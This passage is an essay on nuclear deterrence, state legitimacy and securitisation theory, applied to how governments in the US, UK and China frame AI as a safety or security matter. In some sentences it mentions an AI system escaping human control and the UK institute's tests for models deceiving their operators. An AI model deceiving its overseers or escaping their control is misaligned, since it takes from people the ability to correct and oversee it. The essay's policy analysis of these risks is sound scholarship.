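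Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* that because the purpose of national security is the nation's survival, a policy that stakes survival on deterrence never failing compromises the legitimacy of national security. Lewis-Jones cites a war game about Taiwan, run by teams from a Washington think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in an all-out nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

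Lewis-Jones argues that states keep such a policy for "ontological security", meaning a stable sense of what they are. On this account, having an enemy and a routine for facing it supports a state's identity even when the routine is physically dangerous. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. A simpler explanation that fits the same facts is that a government may keep its weapons because it expects to be less safe if it gives them up and its rivals do not. If it is right, deterrence is the best protection it can offer alone, and a critic would have to argue instead that it has not tried hard enough to negotiate something better.

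### Scarry's argument from consent

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor best known for her work on pain, would object to nuclear weapons even if deterrence worked perfectly, because of who decides whether to use them. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* describes the case she makes in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). It runs roughly as follows:

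1. People form a social contract, and set up a government, to stop people injuring one another.
2. The contract does this by making large-scale injury depend on the agreement of many people.
3. Under the US Constitution, two groups must agree to a war: Congress, which declares it, and the population, which has to fight it.
4. Nuclear weapons allow a handful of people to kill millions within minutes, so neither group can take part in the decision.
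5. A country that keeps these weapons therefore breaks both the social contract and its constitution.

Scarry's third premise depends on the idea that soldiers ratify a war by turning up. She points out that some 250,000 men deserted from the Confederate army, and that Winston Churchill, who wanted to intervene in Russia after the First World War, complained to Lloyd George that the soldiers would not let him. Missiles cannot refuse to fight as soldiers can. Congress has formally declared war in five conflicts, most recently the Second World War, and has not done so since the invention of the atomic bomb.

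Consent also requires knowledge. Scarry counts nine occasions when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to doing so. The public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

*Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues, among other objections, that political thinkers have long made room for rule by one person in an emergency. The Roman Republic allowed for a dictator, and the later doctrine of "reason of state" let a ruler act alone to preserve the state. This counts against the second premise, though a Roman dictator normally had to give up his powers within six months, whereas an American president always has the launch codes. The review also notes that Congress gave the president the authority to react quickly. Scarry could reply that a legislature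 may not delegate a power whose whole purpose was to prevent one person from deciding.

The objection about speed is stronger. Presidents have only minutes to decide because an enemy strike could destroy America's land-based missiles before they leave the ground. If the government took those missiles off high alert, it could still retaliate from submarines, and the president would have hours or days to consult Congress. So the haste in the fourth premise comes largely from how the United States deploys its weapons. But extra time would not by itself give Congress a vote, and the population would still have nothing it could refuse to do.

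The reviewer also finds Scarry's either/or conclusion too simple, since the world's stockpile fell from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000 in 2015. Her history has another weakness, which is that Congress did not declare war over Korea or Vietnam, although both wars lasted for years and needed large numbers of conscripts. Congress had time to vote on those wars, so something besides nuclear weapons must have contributed to Congress's decline.

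Scarry also thinks the United States has failed its people more literally, by not giving them shelters. In *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (Ablow, 2019), she said that Swiss law requires every house to have a fallout shelter, on a principle the Swiss call "equality of survival". She said the American government has built elaborate shelters for the president and the people around him, while persuading the public that shelters for everybody else are ridiculous.

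### How the bomb made the state stronger

Less than a year after Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country, the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb. Private companies could not own the material or any plant that could produce it in quantity, and nobody could patent an invention useful only in atomic weapons. The national government kept its monopoly while the Baruch Plan for international control made no headway at the United Nations.

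Congress also created a class of information called "restricted data", which covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission chose to release it. Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if they were a private scientist who had never worked for the government. Congress set death as the maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States.

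In 1979 a federal judge relied on a later version of this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had worked it out from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, but the judge's order had kept the article out of print for about six months.

In the United States, control over the use of nuclear weapons passed to one person, the president, who can order a launch without the approval of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. A military officer stays nearby with a 40-pound case containing what the president needs to give the order. The president also has launch codes, which Jimmy Carter once sent to the cleaners in a jacket pocket. During the impeachment proceedings of 1974, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people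 would be dead in 25 minutes.

In Deudney's view, nuclear weapons have done harm by making states more "monarchic", more secretive and less accountable to voters. Hobbes had tied the state's authority to its ability to protect people, but the destructiveness of nuclear weapons reduced that ability while increasing the state's security authority. Because a leaked design or a stolen warhead might lead to a city's destruction, officials could justify far more secrecy and central control than they ever could have for artillery.

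### Why people went on believing in the state

If Herz was right that loyalty follows protection, nuclear weapons should eventually have caused governments to lose their perceived legitimacy. It is hard to name a country where this happened.

The most obvious explanation is that deterrence appeared to work. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people tend to judge a government by what has happened to them. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would still have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 9 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it can't rule out a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would make a nuclear war within an average lifetime more likely than not.

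Governments had also kept the close calls secret, so people lacked most of the evidence when they judged whether the state was protecting them. This helps explain why they believed it was, but does not help show that the belief was justified.

A second explanation is that the danger seemed remote. Scarry told Ablow that people who learn the facts about nuclear weapons lose interest after about ten minutes, because they confuse what has not happened yet with what is imaginary. She argued that if a nuclear war takes 10,000 steps, governments have already completed 9,999, including building the missiles and assigning them to cities, and only the order to launch remains. She added that people who feel for one or two victims find it very difficult to feel for millions.

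But the danger did not always seem remote. In the 1950s and early 1960s, scientists found that weapons tests were spreading cancer-causing fallout around the world, and Deudney notes that the resulting alarm helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Frightened people pressed their governments to negotiate rather than renouncing them, because only governments could sign a treaty. So remoteness may explain why most people ignored the bomb most of the time, but not why they stayed loyal to their governments when they were paying attention.

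The third explanation is that states had other things to offer. According to Stirk, Herz himself wrote in 1978 that providing welfare had helped to legitimise Western states, and that many poorer countries had skipped this phase. Inkstick's *The Future and the Bomb* argues that the cost of modernising nuclear arsenals is hastening the decline of state legitimacy because it leaves less money for hospitals and schools. This argument works only if people value a state partly for its hospitals and schools. If they do, a state can fail at one kind of protection without losing their loyalty.

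Neutral countries provide a rough test of these explanations. Cold War Austria had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally to deter an attack, and a war between the two blocs on its borders would have covered it in fallout. Austrians still regarded their government as legitimate. Pensions, schools, elections and a national identity can explain this, whereas deterrence by their own side cannot.

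The nuclear danger probably also helped the superpowers' governments because it came from a foreign enemy. Americans feared Soviet missiles and Soviet citizens feared American ones, so both had a reason to rally behind their own government. An American who fears AI may mainly fear companies in California, which her government could regulate, and she may blame it if it does not. An official who wanted to avoid that blame would have a motive to describe AI as a race against China.

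### How far AI resembles the bomb

The US government built the atomic bomb in a secret military project, so when Congress created the government's nuclear monopoly in 1946, it mostly transferred the government's own property from the army to a civilian agency. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government that wanted a similar monopoly today would have to take those systems from the companies and their shareholders, and interfere with services that many people already use. Scarry's complaint about consent also applies to the heads of these companies, since no voter elected them. But they lack a president's legal powers, and the US government can overrule them, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic take two models offline.

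Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. No AI system has killed people on a similar scale, so a government that wants emergency powers over AI has no comparable event to point to. The difference is smaller for extinction, because the claim that nuclear war could cause it also depends on models. Deudney writes that people feared from the beginning that nuclear war might wipe out humanity, but that it was unclear how until scientists studied damage to the ozone layer in the 1970s and nuclear winter in the 1980s. Those models rest on well-understood physics, though, and scientists could learn how dust affects the climate from major volcanic eruptions. The closest equivalent for AI is experiments on how current systems behave, which may not reveal what a much more capable system would do.

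A hydrogen bomb has almost no peaceful use, and a country can run nuclear power stations without owning one, although the two rely on some of the same materials and knowledge. The peaceful and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes AI as a "general-purpose capability" that has already entered biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making, where it changes the speed and scale of existing dangers, including nuclear ones. The same model might help design a vaccine or a pathogen. Congress loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear energy in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors, and the pressure to share AI is likely to be far greater. If prosperity and public services kept people loyal during the Cold War, a state that banned advanced AI to protect them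 might weaken its own support.

Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem of finding warheads. As Deudney explains, they limit the missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons and the places where states may put them. Missile silos are large and fixed, so each side could count the other's from space. The obvious AI equivalent is counting data centres and advanced chips, which are also hard to hide. But while a count of silos gives a fair idea of how much damage a country's land-based missiles could do, a count of data centres is a much weaker guide to the danger. The same building could be used to forecast the weather or to train a superintelligence, and better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Unlike a warhead, a finished model can also be copied on to a few disks.

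The last difference is that someone normally has to order a nuclear attack. Accidents and false alarms have come close to causing one, but where deterrence works, it works because a person with something to lose makes the final decision. Misuse of AI would also involve a person who might be deterred. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no such person, and nobody knows whether threats would affect the system itself.

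A nuclear arsenal can sit unused for decades, whereas with AI the dangerous decision may be the one to build or release the system. Companies take months rather than minutes to make that decision, so a legislature would have time to debate it and vote, provided that the companies told its members what they were building. Scarry thinks such a debate and vote are impossible for a nuclear launch.

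## How a danger becomes a security matter

No event has shown the danger of AI the way Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons, so whether governments treat AI as a security matter depends heavily on who warns of the danger, how they describe it and who believes them. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of this process, called securitisation theory, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the city where it began.

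### Speakers, audiences and exceptional measures

Suppose the treasurer of a football club tells the members that a rival is about to poach the whole team and that the club will fold unless they let him sign contracts without the committee's approval. In the theory's terms, the treasurer is the securitising actor and the rival is the threat. The club is the referent object, the thing whose survival he claims is in danger. The members are the audience, and bypassing the committee is the exceptional measure.

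Buzan and his co-authors treat a claim like the treasurer's as a speech act, meaning that making the claim does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship". Just as a bet needs someone to take it, the treasurer's claim needs members to accept it. *Can the subaltern securitize?* (Bertrand, 2018) explains that shouting "watch out" counts as a warning once somebody hears and understands it, but that for Wæver an issue becomes a security matter only if the audience also agrees.

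Until the audience agrees, the speaker has only made a securitising move. Senator Sanders made one when he called AI a "national emergency" in December 2026, but Congress had not passed his ban on superintelligence, so the move had not yet succeeded. A speaker may also persuade one audience and not another. *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the theory, describes Roe's finding that Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement to the 2003 invasion of Iraq but not the support of the British public.

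The theory cannot be used to determine whether a threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, which turned out to be false, but a president could persuade people of a real threat in much the same way. Calling the warnings about AI and extinction "securitisation" is therefore not an argument against them, and someone who fully believes them could use the theory to work out why they have persuaded so few legislators.

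### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Many dangers that security officials deal with involve no enemy and no emergency. Some scholars had concluded that risk was simply a new form of security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to dangers that may never occur. Corry argued in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* that describing something as a risk is a different speech act from describing it as a threat.

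An arsonist on the loose is a threat to a village, and the villagers may put up with a curfew until the police catch him. Thatched roofs are a risk, a condition that makes a serious fire more likely, and the village can respond with building rules, water tanks and wider gaps between houses. These precautions never end, because the conditions that make a fire possible never quite disappear. If the villagers simply argue about whether to spend the money on tiles or a new hall, fire safety has become ordinary politics.

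The table adapts a comparison by Rhinard and colleagues to AI.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the danger | Direct harm to something whose survival matters | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What they ask for | Defence | Better management and more resilience | A good balance with other aims |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, such as safety margins | Trade-offs |
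| A possible AI policy | Racing to build a system before an enemy does | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Weighing the benefits of chatbots in schools against their cost |

Frightening language does not always lead to measures from the first column. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* notes that people often discuss climate change in apocalyptic terms, yet governments have mostly responded with piecemeal, technocratic policies. It argues that this happens because apocalyptic politics combines the logic of security with the logic of risk. Sunak's speech on AI followed the same pattern when it raised the risk of extinction and then announced a testing institute.

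### Twenty-five American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the distinction to the United States. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. They used software to label passages with thirty codes, some from the theory and others added after a first reading. "Security" came up 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". The code "catastrophic" overlapped with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization", so the writers who worried about catastrophe do not seem to have been thinking mainly about armies.

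The clearest contrast was between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

| Share of all codings in the text | Biden's executive order | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the order as risk-based and the commission's report as threat-based. In the order, "regulation" outnumbered "militarization" by almost 13 to 1, and "risk" alone accounted for 42.24 per cent of the codings. In the commission's report, "militarization" outnumbered "regulation" by about 3 to 1, and there were 696 references to China. "Militarization" was even more prominent, at 43.7 per cent, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.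 Two texts contained no security argument. One of them, a 2024 State Department statement, mentioned neither an enemy nor anything in need of protection.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think these differences arise mainly because each institution describes AI in terms of its own job. They also consider whether the president matters, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call that evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order dealt with security more in terms of indirect consequences. Comparing Biden's order with the commission's report cannot separate the two explanations. The study dates the report to 2019, so the documents come from different presidencies as well as different institutions, and ChatGPT appeared in between. An executive order also consists largely of instructions to officials, so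 it would probably cover regulation at length whoever wrote it.

Most of the scientists' statements were about protecting humanity rather than the United States, so they are examples of macrosecuritisation, or securitisation above the level of the single state. Three came from meetings of scientists in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These three warned of catastrophic risks but asked for research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place them on the risk side. Even writers who rejected talk of extinction tended to describe AI's dangers as global. One exception was the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China.

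The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction has been classified as threat-based because it names a threat to humanity's survival, calls for urgency and compares AI with nuclear war. This is debatable, since a statement that short can also be read as describing a risk. It also compares AI with pandemics, and it uses the word "risk" and asks for "mitigation", which is how people usually talk about risks. It does not ask anyone to suspend a rule or keep a secret.

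Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments treat AI as a risk to manage and, over time, bring it into ordinary politics. They argue that treating something as a threat encourages a permanent sense of crisis and lets states avoid their normal procedures. They admit that treating it as a risk creates a vague insecurity that never goes away. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, so they take the danger seriously. They point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers have to, although the order took its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first.

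Counting codes is a reasonable way to find securitising moves, but it cannot show whether they succeeded. All 25 texts record the words of speakers and journalists, and the counts do not measure how Congress, companies or voters responded. In 2024 another advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people in every area. Only a vote, a budget or a change of policy could show that anybody with the power to act had agreed, however often the commission's report used the word "adversary".

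### Britain renames an institute

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the British government's plans for its new institute, whose remit covered both safety and security. The institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its researchers planned to test AI models for abilities that might help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as discrimination, weaknesses in safeguards, and behaviour that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving human operators.

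On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse of AI.

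Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias. When the institute opened, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave tools for checking training data for bias as an example of what the institute would provide. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He added that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so he still treated loss of control as a concern, though he left it until the end of the letter.

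The government's language changed more than the institute's remit did. In 2023 ministers worried about unexpected progress in a technology and wanted to protect "the UK and humanity". In Munich Kyle promised to protect British and allied citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". In Corry's terms, he had moved from describing a risk towards describing a threat. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) similarly says that English speakers talk about safety when something might be faulty, as with aircraft, and about security when they fear an attack. The word "security" does not fit a system that escaped human control well, unless the system itself counts as the attacker.

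Critics thought the institute was abandoning people whom AI might treat unfairly. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, and argued that using the most advanced models for national security could endanger it, because the models are vulnerable to cyber attacks.

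By the 1998 definition, though, Kyle hardly securitised anything. Fraud ruins people's lives, but it does not threaten the country's survival. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, a ministerial decision had created the institute without legislation, so Kyle did not need an audience to approve the new name. He did not ask for exceptional powers either, and the institute still depended on the companies' consent.

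A second group of scholars, often called the Paris School, would find the case more interesting, because they look for securitisation in the routines of officials rather than in speeches. *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes Didier Bigo's argument that police, border and intelligence officers bring migration, terrorism and drug trafficking together as one security problem, which pushes aside other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of inequality. Something similar happened to the institute, where biological weapons, fraud and images of child abuse stayed together under the heading of security while discrimination went elsewhere. The institute also drew closer to the defence and policing ministries.

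The language has since become more neutral. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that mentions neither humanity nor an enemy. In July 2026 the UK government broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as its *Machinery of Government changes* records.

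### China and a word with two meanings

The change Kyle announced would have been hard to explain in Chinese, because Chinese engineers and officials usually use one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026) uses the British renaming to show the problem in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*. In Zhao's example, the makers of a driverless car have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could still install a software update that changes what the car's sensors detect. Reviewers who call both kinds of problem *anquan* may recheck the list of hazards and never ask about attackers. Zhao therefore wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word for protective measures such as guarding embassies, for security.

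The Chinese government was presenting AI as a security matter well before the extinction warnings of 2023. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government did this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng traces this strategy to China's long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology, its leaders' concern for the security of their own rule, and rivalry with other great powers. Although nobody can vote the government out, it still has to persuade local officials and firms, because they do much of the work of developing AI. Zeng also thinks the strategy could backfire by turning China inward and damaging the industry it was supposed to help.

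According to Forsyth's *Book Review*, Zeng argues in a later book on Chinese AI that economic priorities are more important than security and that policy is less unified than outsiders assume. Forsyth finds the evidence for the second claim less convincing. If Zeng is right, a theory with one speaker and one audience simplifies the process, because a city government may repeat Beijing's language about security mainly to attract investment.

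According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT's worldwide success made the Chinese government fear both that China was losing ground to the United States and that generative AI would threaten the ruling ideology and the regime. The government responded with rules to preserve stability at home. The danger in this case is a chatbot producing political content the government considers wrong, which has little to do with extinction.

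In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) found the same concern in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They compared laws, orders and strategies from China, the United States and the European Union by mapping which terms appear within about fifteen words of each other. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more connections than any other term and was most closely associated with "stability". In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health", and in the American ones to "robustness", meaning that a system keeps working under difficult conditions. The Chinese network also centred on generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments that all promise "AI safety" are trying to govern different things.

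Their evidence about which words are associated with *anquan* is stronger than their evidence that *anquan* is important. In the English texts, connections to other words are split between "safety" and "security", while *anquan* combines the connections of both. It would therefore tend to rank higher even if Chinese officials were no more concerned with security than anyone else. The association with stability was also only slightly stronger than the one with testing, at 0.242 against 0.226 on a scale where 1 means that two words always appear together.

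The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, while also relying on AI for economic growth. In February 2025, the same month Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, China launched its own counterpart to the safety institutes. It is known in English as the China AI Safety and Development Association, but *anquan*, the Chinese word translated as "safety", can equally mean "security".

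### Objections to the theory

Securitisation theory explains how people come to accept something as a threat, but it doesn't distinguish real threats from false ones, so critics may reasonably ask how it helps a government decide what to do. Bush's claims about Iraq and an accurate warning about a pandemic would both count as securitisation if people believed them. Defenders can reply that engineers and doctors already study whether dangers are real, and that political scientists have a different job. That is a fair reply, but it means that critics can't use the theory alone to show that a government has exaggerated or ignored a danger. For example, a critic who says officials have exaggerated the threat from AI needs evidence about how dangerous AI is.

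The theory can also overlook real dangers when the people who face them cannot speak out. Bertrand cites Jackson's research on post-Soviet Central Asia, where women had almost no public voice and the trafficking of women for prostitution received less attention than terrorism and drugs. On a strict reading of the theory, trafficking was not a security matter there, because nobody with enough influence had made it one. Some scholars try to correct this by speaking for people who are silenced, but Bertrand argues that this repeats the problem, because those people still do not speak for themselves. Anyone who claims to speak for humanity about AI faces the same difficulty.

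Other critics complain that the theory's main terms are vague. Stritzel (2007) finds tensions between its ideas of the speech act, the speaker and the audience. If saying "security" is enough to change the situation, the audience hardly matters, but if the audience has to agree, the words alone change nothing. Buzan and his co-authors required only that a claim "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and did not explain how to measure resonance. Wæver himself has accepted that "audience" needs a better definition.

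One remedy is to look for what some scholars call the enabling audience, the people whose agreement gives the speaker the power to act. For the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed, that audience is Congress and the president, and anyone can check whether they have agreed. Opinion polls would still help explain why politicians voted as they did. For the British institute, the enabling audience was the same minister who made the announcement, which suggests that securitisation theory in its original form does not fit that case.

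It is harder to say what counts as an exceptional measure. The Sanders–Casar bill is drastic, since it would threaten people with prison for building certain software, yet Congress would be passing it by the normal procedure, with debates and a vote. Officials can also do something extraordinary by routine means. *'Securitization' revisited* describes Basaran's research on waiting zones inside airports, which often rest on ordinary laws even though they may look like a suspension of the normal rules. Some scholars have therefore stopped using exceptional measures as the test. But then almost anything a security agency does, even routine purchasing, could count as securitisation. It seems better to keep the strict test for claims that a government has gained exceptional powers, and to describe slower changes, like those at the British institute, as changes in what security officials handle.

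The last complaint is that many of the theory's users treat security language as suspect before they examine the danger. According to a Central European University thesis by Rataj, Claudia Aradau sees the logic of security as exclusionary and anti-democratic, and therefore always bad. She proposes desecuritisation, which means returning an issue to democratic politics. Wæver also warned that states may use securitisation to expand their power without good reason, and the history of nuclear secrecy gives that warning some support.

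But the definition does not require suspicion of security language, which is a political judgement that people have added to the theory. If a ship is sinking, the passengers have good reason to let the captain give orders without a vote, and his use of the language of survival does not count against him. They should judge him by whether the ship really is sinking, whether his orders would help, and whether he gives up the extra authority once everyone is ashore. Anyone who opposes all talk of AI as a threat to survival has to assume that ordinary politics would deal with the danger in time, and that assumption needs evidence as much as the warning does.

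## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Nobody has authority over humanity as a whole, so scientists who warn that AI could kill everyone have to persuade governments, each of which is responsible for only one country. A country's leaders may believe the warning and still decide that their country should build the technology first.

Their decision depends partly on what they are trying to protect. A more powerful American AI system may look like protection if the aim is to protect the United States. But if they want to protect humanity from any system that people cannot control, an American system is as dangerous as a Chinese one.

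### Security above the level of the state

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at first studied mainly states and regions. States easily come to see one another as threats, but a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity struggles to find an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they turned to attempts to win that audience.

In *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, Dalaqua (2011) explains that a macrosecuritisation has the same parts as any other securitisation but can also organise smaller ones beneath it. During the Cold War, for example, governments reinterpreted local conflicts as part of the struggle between East and West. Buzan and Wæver call such a set of linked securitisations a constellation. They compare macrosecuritisations by the level of the referent object, the number of policy areas they reach, and the support they win from the relevant audiences.

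They also argue that a macrosecuritisation is easier to establish and maintain if it rests on a universalism, a belief that is claimed to hold for everyone, and they distinguish four kinds. Inclusive universalisms, such as liberalism and communism, are presented as ways to improve life for all. Exclusive ones, such as Nazism, rank one group above the rest. The third kind is used to defend the existing order between states, and the fourth concerns physical threats to humanity, such as nuclear war. The claim that AI could cause extinction belongs to the fourth kind. A promise to save the world by ensuring that democracies get the technology first belongs to the inclusive kind, and in practice it can be hard to tell apart from ordinary national rivalry. During the Cold War, for example, both superpowers said they were acting for humanity.

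Dalaqua studied campaigners who wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. They described an existential threat, insisted it was urgent and offered a way out, as securitisation theory predicts. They did not get their treaty, but their alarming language gave them a louder voice in military affairs than such groups usually have. A securitising move can therefore put an issue on the agenda without producing the measure its proponents want.

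### Sears on what great powers accept

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wanted governments to adopt humanity as a referent object, meaning something that security policy aims to protect. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) compared the established approaches of human security, which focuses on individuals, and national security, which focuses on states, with his own approach, existential security. This focuses on humankind's survival of man-made dangers that could destroy civilisation or, at worst, cause extinction. He warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

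In his doctoral thesis, completed shortly before his death, Sears asked why states so often fail to act on them. He called this macrosecuritisation failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger. He examined ten cases, and the last column of the table gives a main outcome of each.

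| Danger | Sears's verdict | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Biological weapons | Success | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Hole in the ozone layer | Success | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Nuclear winter | Success | Superpower arms cuts from the late 1980s |
| Atomic energy under national control | Failure | No agreement in 1946 |
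| Existence of nuclear weapons | Failure | A ban in 2017 that no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Global warming | Failure | Agreements too weak to stop it |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Many declarations, few emergency measures |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | A convention that the United States never ratified |
| AI | Failure, as of his thesis | No binding limits on the most advanced systems |

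In the thesis explanation reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears starts from the absence of any world body that could act for humanity. The great powers decide instead, and their leaders hear two competing accounts of the same danger. In one, humanity is at risk and everyone must show restraint. In the other, the nation is at risk and must stay ahead of its rivals. The great powers can agree when leaders accept the first account, but when they accept the second, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

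Sears thought three conditions affect whether governments accept the case for protecting the nation or the case for protecting humanity: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. A stable distribution of power makes restraint less risky. In a separate paper, he argued that only China, Russia and the United States had the means to endanger humanity. If so, few governments would have to agree.

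Not everyone would judge the ten cases as Sears did. In the obituary *Nathan Sears*, his Cambridge colleague Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) write that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They think scholars have neglected the role of time, because anyone who warns of extinction is asking people to accept that humanity's time may be finite.

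A simpler explanation, which also fits most of the table, is that the language matters less than the size of the sacrifice. The successful agreements mostly required the great powers to give up things they could do without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, generals doubted the usefulness of germ weapons, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The failed efforts would have required giving up coal, oil or the bomb itself. On this account, superintelligence looks very hard to renounce, but that depends on what leaders believe. A ban is an enormous sacrifice for a president who thinks superintelligence would obey the country that built it, and a very small one for a president who thinks nobody could control it.

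### The plan to put the bomb under international control

Some scientists saw the atomic bomb as a danger to everybody before anyone had used it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had been calling for international control since 1944. In June 1945 a committee of physicists led by James Franck told the US government in a secret report that it could not keep its discoveries to itself and that an arms race would follow. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up an international Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals.

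President Truman had already asked the State Department for a plan. By March, Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power scheme, had proposed an international agency to inspect and regulate atomic energy everywhere. The United States would gradually hand over its materials, factories and knowledge to this agency. Craig explains in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept, because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own atomic work while the Americans still had bombs. It would then have had to trust an agency dominated by the West to take those bombs away.

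The plan was also too risky for Washington. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets, and Truman's advisers feared that the United States would hand over the bomb and then discover that Stalin had secretly built one. According to Craig, Truman then turned to the financier Bernard Baruch for a new version, so that the United States would not get the blame when the idea failed.

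Baruch presented his plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Lewis-Jones quotes him telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. Baruch described a threat to humanity, but his terms protected his own country. The United States would hand over nothing until a complete system of inspection was working. Under the plan, the Security Council could punish any country it caught with an atomic project, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. Stalin knew that the Americans were aware of the Soviet project, so agreeing would have invited his own punishment. In December the Soviet government declined to endorse the plan.

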